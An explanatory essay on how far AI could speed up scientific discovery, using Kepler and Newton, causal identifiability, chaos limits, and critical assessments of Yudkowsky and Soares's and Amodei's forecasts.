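# How far AI can speed up scientific generalisation by planning experiments and finding patterns in data

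## How science moves from data to general models

Scientific generalisation is the step from particular observations to a model that predicts cases unlike those observed. For example, astronomers can use records of Mars's past positions to find a rule that predicts its position on any future night. A theory that also predicts the path of a comet nobody has yet seen is more general. Generalising is hard because many models usually fit the existing observations, and most of them predict new cases incorrectly.

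Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now search large datasets for patterns, propose explanations and select experiments, and in some laboratories they direct the robots that carry out the experiments. How much time this can save depends on what moving from data to general models involves. Planetary astronomy between about 1570 and 1690 shows the stages clearly. The Danish nobleman Tycho Brahe measured the positions of the planets, the German astronomer Johannes Kepler found three short laws in Brahe's measurements, and Isaac Newton found a law of force that accounted for Kepler's laws and much else.

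### From measurements to a regularity

Brahe worked for more than thirty years with large sighting instruments, before the telescope was invented. *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*, on the website Kepler's Discovery, puts the accuracy of his observations at about two arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about thirty arcminutes wide. Ptolemy, whose system astronomers had used since antiquity, claimed an accuracy no better than ten arcminutes.

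Even a good record of this kind contains no predictions. To make one, someone has to find a regularity, which is a stable pattern in data that may or may not reflect the mechanism that produced it. The first regularity Kepler proposed did not reflect the mechanism. In 1596 he suggested that the five regular solids (the cube, the tetrahedron and so on), nested inside one another with spheres between them, fix the spacing of the six known planets. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), once Kepler had used a different sphere for Mercury, the scheme agreed with Copernicus's figures to within 5 percent for every planet except Jupiter. Only five such solids are possible, which seemed to explain why there were exactly six planets, until the discovery of a seventh, Uranus, in 1781.

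In 1600 Kepler joined Brahe near Prague and took on the orbit of Mars. He began with a traditional model, in which Mars moves on a circle with the Sun off centre and appears to move at a steady angular speed from a second off-centre point, the equant. After at least seventy trials, his model gave the direction of Mars from the Sun to within two arcminutes, which was as finely as Brahe's data could test it. That fit alone gave no reason to reject the model, but Kepler also checked the distances between Mars and the Sun and found that the model got them wrong. When he moved the circle to correct them, the error in direction rose to as much as eight arcminutes.

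An error of eight arcminutes is about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width, and it was within the margin Ptolemy allowed himself. But Brahe's observations were accurate enough that Kepler could not ignore it. Kepler's Discovery quotes him, in translation, as writing that these eight minutes had "led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy".

Kepler's hypothesis space, the set of candidate models he was considering, contained circles with an equant. No setting of their parameters gave both the directions and the distances, so he had to consider other shapes. He tried an egg-shaped oval, found that the true path lay midway between the oval and the circle, and by 1605 had arrived at the ellipse. Brahe's observations alone did not establish the ellipse. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, another curve, which Kepler called "puffy-cheeked", also matched them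 to within their accuracy. Kepler rejected that curve because of a mistake in his own calculation, and he settled on the ellipse partly by reasoning about a magnetic force from the Sun, an idea that later physicists discarded.

What came out of this work were the three statements now called Kepler's laws:

- Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.
- The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
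- The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun, or T² ∝ a³.

Kepler's third law lets anyone calculate a planet's orbital period from its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, and the square root of 5.2³ is 11.9, which is Jupiter's period in years. Kepler's laws also predicted events that nobody had seen. He calculated that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631. Kepler died in 1630, but Pierre Gassendi watched the crossing from Paris, according to the European Southern Observatory (ESO). Kepler's tables also implied a transit of Venus in 1639 that he had never pointed out. Jeremiah Horrocks observed it, and Gingerich (2005), in *Credentialing Kepler*, counts this as further proof that Kepler's work was superior.

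All of these were new cases of the same kind, planets going round the Sun. Kepler's rules worked much less well for the Moon, and he thought that comets travelled in straight lines. He also hadn't convinced everyone about the planets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, by 1680 Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits with about equal accuracy, and only two used the rule of equal areas.

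### From a regularity to a mechanistic model

Newton supplied a mechanistic model, meaning one that describes how a system's parts produce its behaviour and can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed the system. In Newton's model, the parts are masses, and each attracts every other with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

The first stage of the argument takes two lines. Christiaan Huygens had shown that the force needed to hold a body in a circle of radius r with period T varies as r/T². Kepler's third law makes T² proportional to r³, so the force varies as r/r³, which is 1/r². Software has since recovered the same law from orbital data. But planets do not move in circles at constant speed, and Newton knew that an approximate premise gives only an approximate conclusion. He therefore looked for a more sensitive test. For a nearly circular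 orbit he proved that the force varies as distance to the power n, where

n = (180/θ)² − 3

and θ is the angle, in degrees and as seen from the centre of force, between the orbit's farthest point and its nearest. If the orbit keeps its orientation, θ is 180 and n is exactly −2. If the orbit slowly turns, the drift adds up over many revolutions, so a tiny departure from the inverse square becomes visible. The planets' orbits showed no drift that Newton thought he had to count against the law. The Moon's orbit turns by about 3 degrees per revolution, which gives an exponent of −2.016, and Newton put the excess down to the pull of the Sun.

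The same law describes both the Moon's orbit and a stone falling on Earth, which a curve fitted to the positions of Mars could not do. With modern figures, a stone near the Earth's surface falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The Moon is about sixty times as far from the Earth's centre, so the pull there should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker, and the Moon should fall away from a straight line by about 1.4 millimetres in a second. Calculating the fall from the Moon's distance and its orbital period of 27.3 days gives the same figure.

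Newton then applied the law of gravity to phenomena that Kepler's laws did not cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his answers and the problems he left open, some of which took later mathematicians decades to solve.

| Phenomenon | What the law of gravitation added | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Comets | Curved paths around the Sun, with errors under one arcminute for the comet of 1723; a proposed return every 75 years for the comet of 1682 | Which other comets return |
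| Tides | The Sun and the Moon as the cause | Any adequate theory of how the seas respond, which Laplace developed in the 1770s |
| Shape of the Earth | A flattened globe, with gravity that varies by latitude | The effect of uneven density inside the Earth |
| Jupiter and Saturn | Mutual attraction as the cause of their irregular motion | The period of the irregularity, which Newton got wrong |
| The Moon | The Sun's pull as the cause of its irregular motion | Half of the observed turning of its orbit |

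The last row could have refuted the theory. Newton's calculation gave only about half of the observed turning of the Moon's orbit, and the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut at first proposed adding a term to the inverse-square law. Two decades after Newton's death, Clairaut resolved the discrepancy without changing the law.

If every mass attracts every other, the planets disturb one another's orbits, and Kepler's laws cannot be exactly true. Newton wrote that a planet traces a new orbit each time it goes round. His mechanistic model was more general than Kepler's laws because it also predicted where they would fail. Eighteenth-century astronomers used these small departures from the laws as their strongest evidence for gravitation.

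Newton had no account of how gravity acts across empty space, and Huygens called the principle of attraction absurd for that reason. A model can be mechanistic at one level without explaining the level below it. Newton's way of working also failed on the harder problem of fluid resistance, even though his data were good. He took much the same approach, using pendulums and balls dropped inside St Paul's Cathedral, and wrote the resistance as a sum of separate contributions. Jean d'Alembert later showed that one of these, the part supposed to come from the fluid's inertia alone, does not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton had achieved only a curve-fit, and small irregularities that he dismissed as experimental error were evidence against his formula.

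### Why observation can leave explanations tied

Sometimes two models fit the data equally well because the data are imprecise. Brahe's observations could not separate the ellipse from the puffy-cheeked curve, but more precise ones could have. In other cases, more precision would not help. Brahe held that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. His system gives the Sun, the Earth and the planets the same relative positions at every moment as Copernicus's does, so even perfect measurements of those positions could not have distinguished the two. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that the available data could not tell the candidate models apart even with perfect analysis. Newton decided between the two systems by considering forces and the solar system's centre of gravity, which always lies in or near the Sun.

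Where scientists can reach the thing they study, they have a more direct remedy. An intervention is a deliberate change to a system, made to see how it responds. Suppose a biologist measures two proteins, A and B, in thousands of cells. On a scale where each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the levels follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8. Perhaps A drives B:

B = 0.8 × A + noise

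Or perhaps B drives A:

A = 0.8 × B + noise

With bell-shaped noise of the right size (a standard deviation of 0.6), both equations produce exactly the same cloud of data points, so measuring a million more cells would not show which equation is right. (With noise of other shapes, passive data can sometimes reveal the direction of cause.) Suppose the biologist then forces A up to 2 and changes nothing else. The average of B rises to 1.6 if A drives B, but stays at 0 if B drives A, because A then has no effect on B. Ten cells would be enough to distinguish the two cases. If B drives A, the average of B across ten cells would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a result near 1.6 would be about five standard deviations away.

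This experiment cannot rule out a third protein, C, that drives both A and B, because B would also stay at 0 in that case when the biologist forces A. To distinguish "B drives A" from "C drives both", the biologist has to force B and watch A. A biologist who hadn't thought of C would see B stay at 0 and conclude confidently, and perhaps wrongly, that B drives A. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, builds a system to address this problem. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, only moves probability among models already on the list, so the system also needs a way to detect that the list is inadequate and add models to it.

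Observations from sufficiently different circumstances can partly substitute for experimental intervention. Astronomers could not change a planet's motion, so they used evidence from moons, comets and pendulums. Comets were especially useful because they cross the space between the planets at steep angles, which let astronomers test the Sun's force where no planet goes.

### The four tasks of discovery

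Discovery, on this account, involves four tasks: forming hypotheses, choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results.

Kepler was forming hypotheses when he proposed ovals and an ellipse. In Murphy's system, a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, forms hypotheses by proposing new equations when the existing candidates predict badly.

Choosing experiments means deciding what to measure or change next, as when the biologist switches from forcing A to forcing B. Software can now rank possible experiments by how much information each is expected to yield, given current beliefs. Statisticians call this method Bayesian experimental design.

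Brahe's share of the work was running experiments, which took most of his life. In self-driving laboratories, robotic equipment now prepares and measures samples, and an algorithm uses each result to choose the next experiment. People set the goal and the limits of this closed loop.

Kepler was interpreting data when he treated a discrepancy of eight arcminutes as a refutation of his model instead of a nuisance. AI agents can do some of this, but unevenly. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on investigating simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. The strongest model passed about half of the worlds, and the model that made the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

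It is hard to judge how much speeding up one task shortens the whole process. Brahe observed for over thirty years, and Kepler took about five to work out from the data that Mars's orbit is an ellipse. Kepler fitted an earlier circular orbit to only four observations and tested it on twelve, so a planner who knew in advance what to look for might have needed far fewer nights of observation. But all twelve were oppositions, when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars. These happen about every 26 months, so collecting twelve would still have taken more than twenty years.

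AI systems may speed up scientific generalisation by choosing better experiments, running them faster and finding regularities in large datasets. Views differ on how far this can go and what limits remain where new data are slow or costly to get, as some researchers argue they increasingly are. One view is that better reasoning can replace many experiments, because existing data support more conclusions than people have drawn from them. Another is that AI will speed up discovery about tenfold, with further gains limited by physical processes that nobody can hurry. A third is that the pace of discovery depends on measurement and institutions, so faster reasoning changes it only where instruments, funding and approval keep up.

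## The view that better reasoning can replace many experiments

A faster thinker than Kepler could have used Brahe's notebooks to discover sooner that planets move in ellipses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argues that a much better reasoner would also need far fewer observations. He presented this view in a short story in 2008, and he and Nate Soares applied it to experiments in 2025, in online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

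### A message of four million bits

In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), the average IQ on Earth is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night, stars begin to change in brightness, about one each second, each by a factor of exactly 256. People record each change as one bit of information, since a star either brightens or dims. The changes stop after a month and a half, when people have recorded 4,194,304 bits.

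Researchers discover that the bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, two theories remain: the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a simple program that updates each cell according to its neighbours. Ten years later the stars flicker again, and the first 128 bits of the new grid are strong evidence against the automaton. Physicists then work out laws of motion for the five-dimensional objects. They have to make a major revision after the third grid, but the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as they expect.

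The senders are far slower and less clever than the humans, who eventually outwit them. The senders represent humanity today, and the humans in the story represent a future AI. Arthur Frost adapted the story for an animated video in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the text.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what data can reveal. A reasoner cannot expect one more bit to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and four million bits could in principle pick out one from 2^4,000,000. He argues that people who hear of such a limit wrongly assume it must be close. To reach it, a reasoner would need Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer could carry out. It considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight and updates the weights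 by Bayes' rule.

Even in the story, the humans could not reach a single theory by reasoning alone. They held two theories for ten years, until new bits let them choose between the two. They found one way to get more from the old data, which was to show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predicted the other 224. This check exposes a model that fits only the rows already seen, but it cannot separate two theories that predict all 256 rows equally well, as with Brahe's system and Copernicus's.

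### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky also made a claim about the real world that people have argued about ever since. He wrote that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, watching through a webcam could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by "the third frame of a falling apple". The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics, but "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", so he was not claiming that three frames would establish it.

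A video needs at least three frames to show acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame falls about 0.5 centimetres by the second and 2.2 centimetres by the third. It falls about three times as far in the second interval as in the first, so it is speeding up.

The frames contain almost nothing that could favour Einstein over Newton. For a fall through a height h, the two theories differ by a fraction of order gh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. For a fall of one metre:

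gh/c² = (9.8 × 1) / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 10⁻¹⁶

Over that metre, the difference in position is less than a tenth of the width of a proton. If each pixel of the camera covers a millimetre, the difference is about a ten-trillionth of a pixel. Averaging over many falls would reduce the random error only by a factor of the square root of their number, so the camera would have to film about 10²⁶ falls. At one fall a second, this would take more than a hundred million times the age of the universe.

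Bayes' rule shows what follows for a perfect reasoner:

odds after the frames = odds before × (probability of the frames under Einstein ÷ probability of the frames under Newton)

The last factor is almost exactly 1, so the odds stay the same and depend only on how strongly the reasoner prefers simple theories. In Solomonoff induction, each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. If relativity took 20 more bits to write down than Newton's law, the odds against it would start at about a million to one and stay there. Yudkowsky acknowledges this limit when he notes that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

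A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames would not even support Newton's law of gravitation. The blogger takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would give Newton's law a high probability and relativity a fairly high one, which is more than Yudkowsky wrote. titotal acknowledges that other readings are possible but sees little value in merely inventing an equation, since a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's law without deducing it.

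According to titotal, several explanations simpler than Newton's fit a falling apple at least as well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might carry an unseen property similar to electric charge. Newton's explanation requires a mass off screen that is about 10²⁵ times larger than anything in the picture.

Filming two apples would make matters worse, because they fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. titotal estimates that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between ordinary objects in the 1790s, but he needed balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a delicate twisting balance and an enclosure that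 kept out moving air.

More data of the same kind would not help much either. titotal points out that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains little more information than one from a Game Boy camera. titotal's two example pictures, an apple and a field of grass, were computer graphics made by programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so an AI that inferred relativity from them would have been wrong about the rules that produced them.

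Yudkowsky's claim is reasonable if it is only about forming hypotheses. The mathematics of curved space existed before Einstein needed it, and a sufficiently fast reasoner could list relativity among many other possibilities. But the calculation above shows that the reasoner could not find out from the frames which possibility is true. No real AI would have so little data, however. titotal makes the same point, and expects that an AI with the observations people had could have found the laws of physics "way, way faster" than they did.

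### Six ways to use thought in place of tests

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a shopping trip, where a faster ride to the shops does not shorten the time spent choosing groceries. They then describe six ways a better reasoner could spend less time waiting for experiments.

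One way to avoid a new experiment is to reread old data, because earlier observations may already contain the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. Rereading takes no laboratory time, but it cannot help when the existing data can't distinguish between the possible explanations, as with the two proteins.

A reasoner can also look for a faster test that is about as reliable, or run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. Suppose a quick test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. The majority result of 21 such tests is right about 97 percent of the time if their errors are independent. But if all 21 use the same contaminated chemical, they may all be wrong, and running more tests with that chemical won't correct the error.

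The fourth way is to combine several tests into one that is harder to interpret. For example, suppose exactly one of eight compounds kills a bacterium. A chemist could test all eight separately, or make three mixtures of four compounds each, arranged so that every compound is in a different combination of mixtures. The pattern of results from the three tests then identifies the right compound. Using mixtures doesn't reduce the number of tests if the compounds interfere with one another, unless the chemist can work out how.

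Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building faster apparatus. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, an AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them, or one that responds to radio signals, so that the AI doesn't have to wait for people to carry out its instructions. They raise these as possibilities and give no evidence that anyone could build them. Designing such a bacterium would probably take many experiments, so it would save time only if the AI then used it often enough.

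An engineer with ten plausible theories can build a device that works whichever of them is true. This avoids having to test the theories, but makes the device more complicated. The approach fails if none of the ten is true. It also helps science less than engineering, because a device that works under every theory need not reveal which one is correct.

Only rereading and the all-purpose device remove the need for a test. The other four methods still need new observations, though they get more from each hour or each run. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people already put more thought into each test when tests are expensive. Programmers release unfinished software and fix what breaks, because trying a change costs them almost nothing. Engineers who build space probes, by contrast, spend years getting the design right, fit in as many instruments as they can, and make the equipment general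 enough to run experiments nobody had thought of at launch. This planning gets more out of each launch, but it doesn't remove the need to send the probe.

### General relativity and the Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as their main historical example. They write that eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, when starlight bending around the Sun was measured during the eclipse of 29 May 1919, and that this delay did not hold up any real progress. In their view, the theory was already clearly correct because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit.

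Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse, not eight. The eight-year figure is right only if the count starts in 1911, when he published a first prediction from an unfinished theory. That prediction was about half the later figure of 1.75 arcseconds. Clouds and the outbreak of war prevented measurement of the bending in 1914, so Einstein corrected the number by reasoning alone. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. But even a theorist of Einstein's ability had the wrong answer between 1911 and 1915, and a successful expedition would have exposed the error.

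Mercury's orbit is a good example of old data that could support a new theory. The orbit slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets explains all but about 43 arcseconds of the turning per century. Urbain Le Verrier found the discrepancy in 1859 and put it at 38 arcseconds, the figure titotal gives. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without any number he could adjust to fit.

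Other explanations could also match the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times a century, so the unexplained turning is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Newton's formula shows that gravity would produce this if it varied with distance to the power −2.00000016 instead of −2. The American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed exactly this change in 1894. Einstein's theory had the advantage that nobody had chosen it to fit Mercury. The Moon's motion later counted against Hall's exponent, so here too astronomers used existing observations to eliminate a rival.

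Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a point when they describe the rule of counting only new observations as a "crutch" for people prone to hindsight and to adjusting their theories. An old observation can support a theory just as strongly as a new one if nobody used it to build the theory. But Mercury's orbit could test relativity only on the motion of a planet. The bending of light was a different kind of case, so astronomers had to observe it to find out whether the theory generalised to it.

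Yudkowsky and Soares add that a fast-thinking civilisation could have tested relativity sooner by observing the effects of black holes, or in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. The satellite test requires spaceflight, and nobody put a satellite into orbit until 1957. They also describe the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) as having two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not, to show that engineers can prepare for both answers. In fact, engineers built a relativistic correction that they could switch on into NTS-2, a test satellite launched in 1977. This limited the harm from a wrong guess, but they still tested the prediction by running the satellite's atomic clock without the correction for about 20 days. They found that its rate matched Einstein's prediction to within about 1 percent, and then switched the correction on.

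The second historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget because the people involved kept finding and removing bottlenecks. Savings of 13 percent in time and 10 percent in cost are modest for a case meant to show how far intelligent people can speed up research, although the planners had already counted on sequencing becoming much cheaper.

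Yudkowsky and Soares also write that researchers mapped most of the human genome in the last two years of the Human Genome Project, but a draft covering about 90 percent of the genome was announced in June 2000, almost three years before the project ended. Progress did speed up, because machines read DNA faster. Nobody deduced the sequence from theory, and the machines read most stretches several times.

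The finished sequence of 2003 also left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly stretches where the same pattern repeats many times. Machines at the time read DNA in short fragments, and fragments from different repeats can be identical, so even perfect analysis could not always have put them in order. Scientists filled the gaps in 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces.

### Limits to prediction

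A scientist who can calculate an experiment's result does not need to run the experiment. How far reasoning can replace experiments therefore depends partly on how far ahead anyone can predict. In some systems, a small error at the start soon makes the calculation useless.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) finds that the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. Even if a player knew the starting position to within the width of an atom, the uncertainty would be as large as the bumpers after 12 bounces.

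Systems that magnify small differences in this way are called chaotic. If the initial error is δ and it grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is δe^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, which in pinball is a little over four bounces. A more intelligent player with the same measurements still could not predict beyond this horizon.

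The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued from limits like these in 2016 that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, just as there is a limit to how precisely a machine tool can cut. He reasoned that the computation needed to simulate the world exactly grows exponentially, so any reasoner has to use simplified models, whose errors accumulate as it looks further ahead. Past some point, in his view, more computing power does not help. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) quotes his argument at length.

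Sotala replies that a limit to prediction does not mean humans are near it. His main evidence comes from a forecasting tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events, such as Greece leaving the European Union. The best volunteers, known as superforecasters, did better than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead.

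The horizon formula suggests why this is strong evidence. Predicting a chaotic system three times as far ahead through better measurement alone requires cubing the ratio Δ/δ. If the initial error were a hundredth of the tolerable error, it would have to shrink to a millionth, which would take measurements ten thousand times more precise. The superforecasters had no such advantage in data. The formula applies only loosely to politics, but the other participants must have been well short of any limit set by their information.

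Sotala also argues that it would be a coincidence if the returns to intelligence ran out at the human level. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on limited energy, and these constraints are unrelated to how much a better reasoner could learn. In the revised version of his paper, Sotala defines capability as learning to predict from small amounts of data, which is close to the ability in Yudkowsky's story. He finds no sign that people have reached the limit of this ability. He adds that what counts as predictable can change. For example, weather forecasters relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory of the atmosphere.

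Chaos prevents long forecasts of particular events, but scientists can still find the laws behind them. A pinball obeys Newton's laws, which Newton found by studying planets and pendulums, whose motion is far easier to predict. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* similarly accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop AI from outsmarting people. In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter suggests asking an AI for plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable events. Experimenters already work this way, as Cavendish did when he shut out moving air instead of trying to calculate its effects.

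How much an AI could learn without new experiments also depends on the field. The Go-playing program AlphaGo improved by studying human games and playing against itself, which worked because the rules of Go are fully known and a computer can simulate them perfectly. Sotala expects that much the same approach could work in mathematics and software security. For human behaviour, he thinks an AI could check many of its predictions against the vast record of conversations already online. But he thinks physics "would probably need novel experiments".

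## The view that AI will speed up discovery about tenfold, within physical limits

When reasoning can't replace new experiments, a field's progress depends on how long those experiments take and how many must be done in sequence. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei used this idea to predict that AI will bring about the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about tenfold, though he calls his predictions guesses. Amodei is a former researcher in biology and neuroscience who now runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI, and he acknowledges that such companies can sound like propagandists when they describe its benefits.

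The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks and can direct people or laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought such a system could exist as early as 2026.

### Returns to intelligence

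Amodei thinks a superintelligence would not transform the world within days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. But he also thinks better reasoning would add more than a little, despite the limits that data and society place on progress. To find a position between these extremes, he borrows from economics and considers the returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets done when the reasoner is more capable and all else stays the same. These returns are low when something else the task needs is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could be in short supply.

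| Limit | Amodei's example | What intelligence might change later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments build on earlier results | Tests in a dish could replace some tests on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | AI could speed up the building of a bigger accelerator |
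| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Better tools could isolate one effect from thousands of others, though long forecasts would stay out of reach |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials | Trials could become cheaper or less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these limits to hold back even a very capable AI at first, but he thinks it will find ways around most of them over time. He says the key question is how fast and in what order this will happen, but he doesn't estimate how long each limit would take to loosen.

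Replacing a slow experiment with a faster one usually requires some slow experiments first. Before biologists can trust a test in a dish, they have to compare its results with those from live animals. Even then, a test that agrees with the animal results for familiar drugs may not generalise to a new kind of drug.

### A few tools that drive most progress

Amodei's step from this framework to a tenfold speed-up relies on his estimate that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He says many of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as CRISPR, which lets biologists change chosen genes, and optogenetics, which makes a nerve cell fire when light shines on it. With CRISPR, a biologist can test whether protein A drives protein B by switching off the gene for A.

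Amodei thinks powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent by supplying many more talented researchers. At ten a year, 5 to 10 years would yield 50 to 100 discoveries, which people alone would take 50 to 100 years to make.

This calculation needs a further assumption. Suppose new tools account for half of progress and arrive ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace. The overall speed-up is then

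0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

A tenfold speedup requires the rest of biology to speed up as well. Amodei assumes it will, because he thinks everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the tools. But the rest can follow slowly. Biologists first reported editing human cells with CRISPR in 2013, and regulators didn't approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023.

### Do the discoveries depend on talent?

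Amodei gives three main reasons for thinking that more intelligence would bring these tools sooner. One is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. The history of optogenetics supports him. Edward Boyden, Feng Zhang and Karl Deisseroth wrote a 2005 paper with two colleagues that showed how to control nerve cells with light. Boyden later helped invent expansion microscopy, which swells a sample so that a microscope can show finer detail. Deisseroth helped invent a way of making brain tissue transparent, and Zhang led one of the first teams to edit human cells with CRISPR.

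Pure chance would rarely produce such a record. If 10,000 laboratories were equally likely to make each of 50 discoveries, the expected number of pairs from the same laboratory would be

(50 × 49 ÷ 2) / 10,000 ≈ 0.12

But if only 100 laboratories had the money, equipment and recruits to compete, the expected number would be about 12, even if all were equally skilled and luck decided between them. Repeated success could therefore result from either scarce talent or scarce resources. Boyden, Zhang and Deisseroth had also worked together at Stanford University, so their later successes are not independent evidence of talent.

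Amodei's next reason is that many discoveries could have come years earlier. He writes that biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. In fact, the Japanese researchers who came across it in 1987 reported only odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, whose purpose nobody knew. In 2005, three groups reported that the stretches between such repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested a defence against infection. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, and in 2012 biochemists showed that they could aim the system's cutting protein at a DNA sequence of their choice. Turning CRISPR into a tool therefore took five to seven years once biologists understood what it does.

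A better reasoner might still have shortened the 18 years before 2005. The clue came from comparing sequences in databases. An AI could do this continuously, but it would have had to wait until someone sequenced the right viruses. Hindsight also makes the delay look more avoidable than it was. In 1987 the repeats were one of many unexplained features of bacterial DNA, and biologists could not know that this one would lead to gene editing. Any estimate of the time they wasted would have to include the oddities that looked just as promising and led nowhere.

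Biologists had the idea for optogenetics, which uses light to control nerve cells, before they had a suitable protein. Francis Crick suggested the approach in 1999. Researchers described a suitable light-sensitive protein from algae in 2003 and demonstrated the technique in nerve cells within two years.

Amodei's remaining reason is that successful projects were often small or began as afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than funding. This pattern could appear even if funding mattered a lot. Suppose 10,000 small projects each have a one in 1,000 chance of a major discovery, and 20 large ones each have a one in 10 chance. On average the small projects produce ten discoveries and the large ones two, although each large project is a hundred times as likely to succeed. Amodei's own list of tools also includes genome sequencing, which the heavily funded Human Genome Project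 did much to advance.

He adds that many, perhaps most, of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them in parallel. CRISPR is a poor example of an independent discovery, since the 2005 clue depended on DNA sequencing. His reasons make it likely that more intelligence would bring some tools sooner, but none of them supports a factor of ten in particular.

### Why not a hundredfold?

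Amodei thinks animal experiments and new instruments need a certain number of rounds, because each round teaches researchers things they could not have deduced. If one round of a mouse experiment takes three months, a laboratory can run 4 rounds in a year and 40 in ten years, however quickly it interprets the results.

He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. He doubts that results could start arriving so soon, but he isn't proposing a ceiling on the rate of discovery, since both would be speed-ups of at least a hundredfold. Working in parallel increases the number of discoveries under way, but each one still needs its own rounds of experiments.

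In online discussions of the essay, some readers found even this too cautious. They saw no reason for AI to stop improving once it was somewhat better than the best human scientists. They also doubted that anyone could be confident the bottlenecks would hold, because AI could put far more reasoning into each one than people ever have. Some suggested that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but he thinks each gain in intelligence will matter less as other factors limit progress. He also writes that his forecast is probably close to the fastest change society could absorb.

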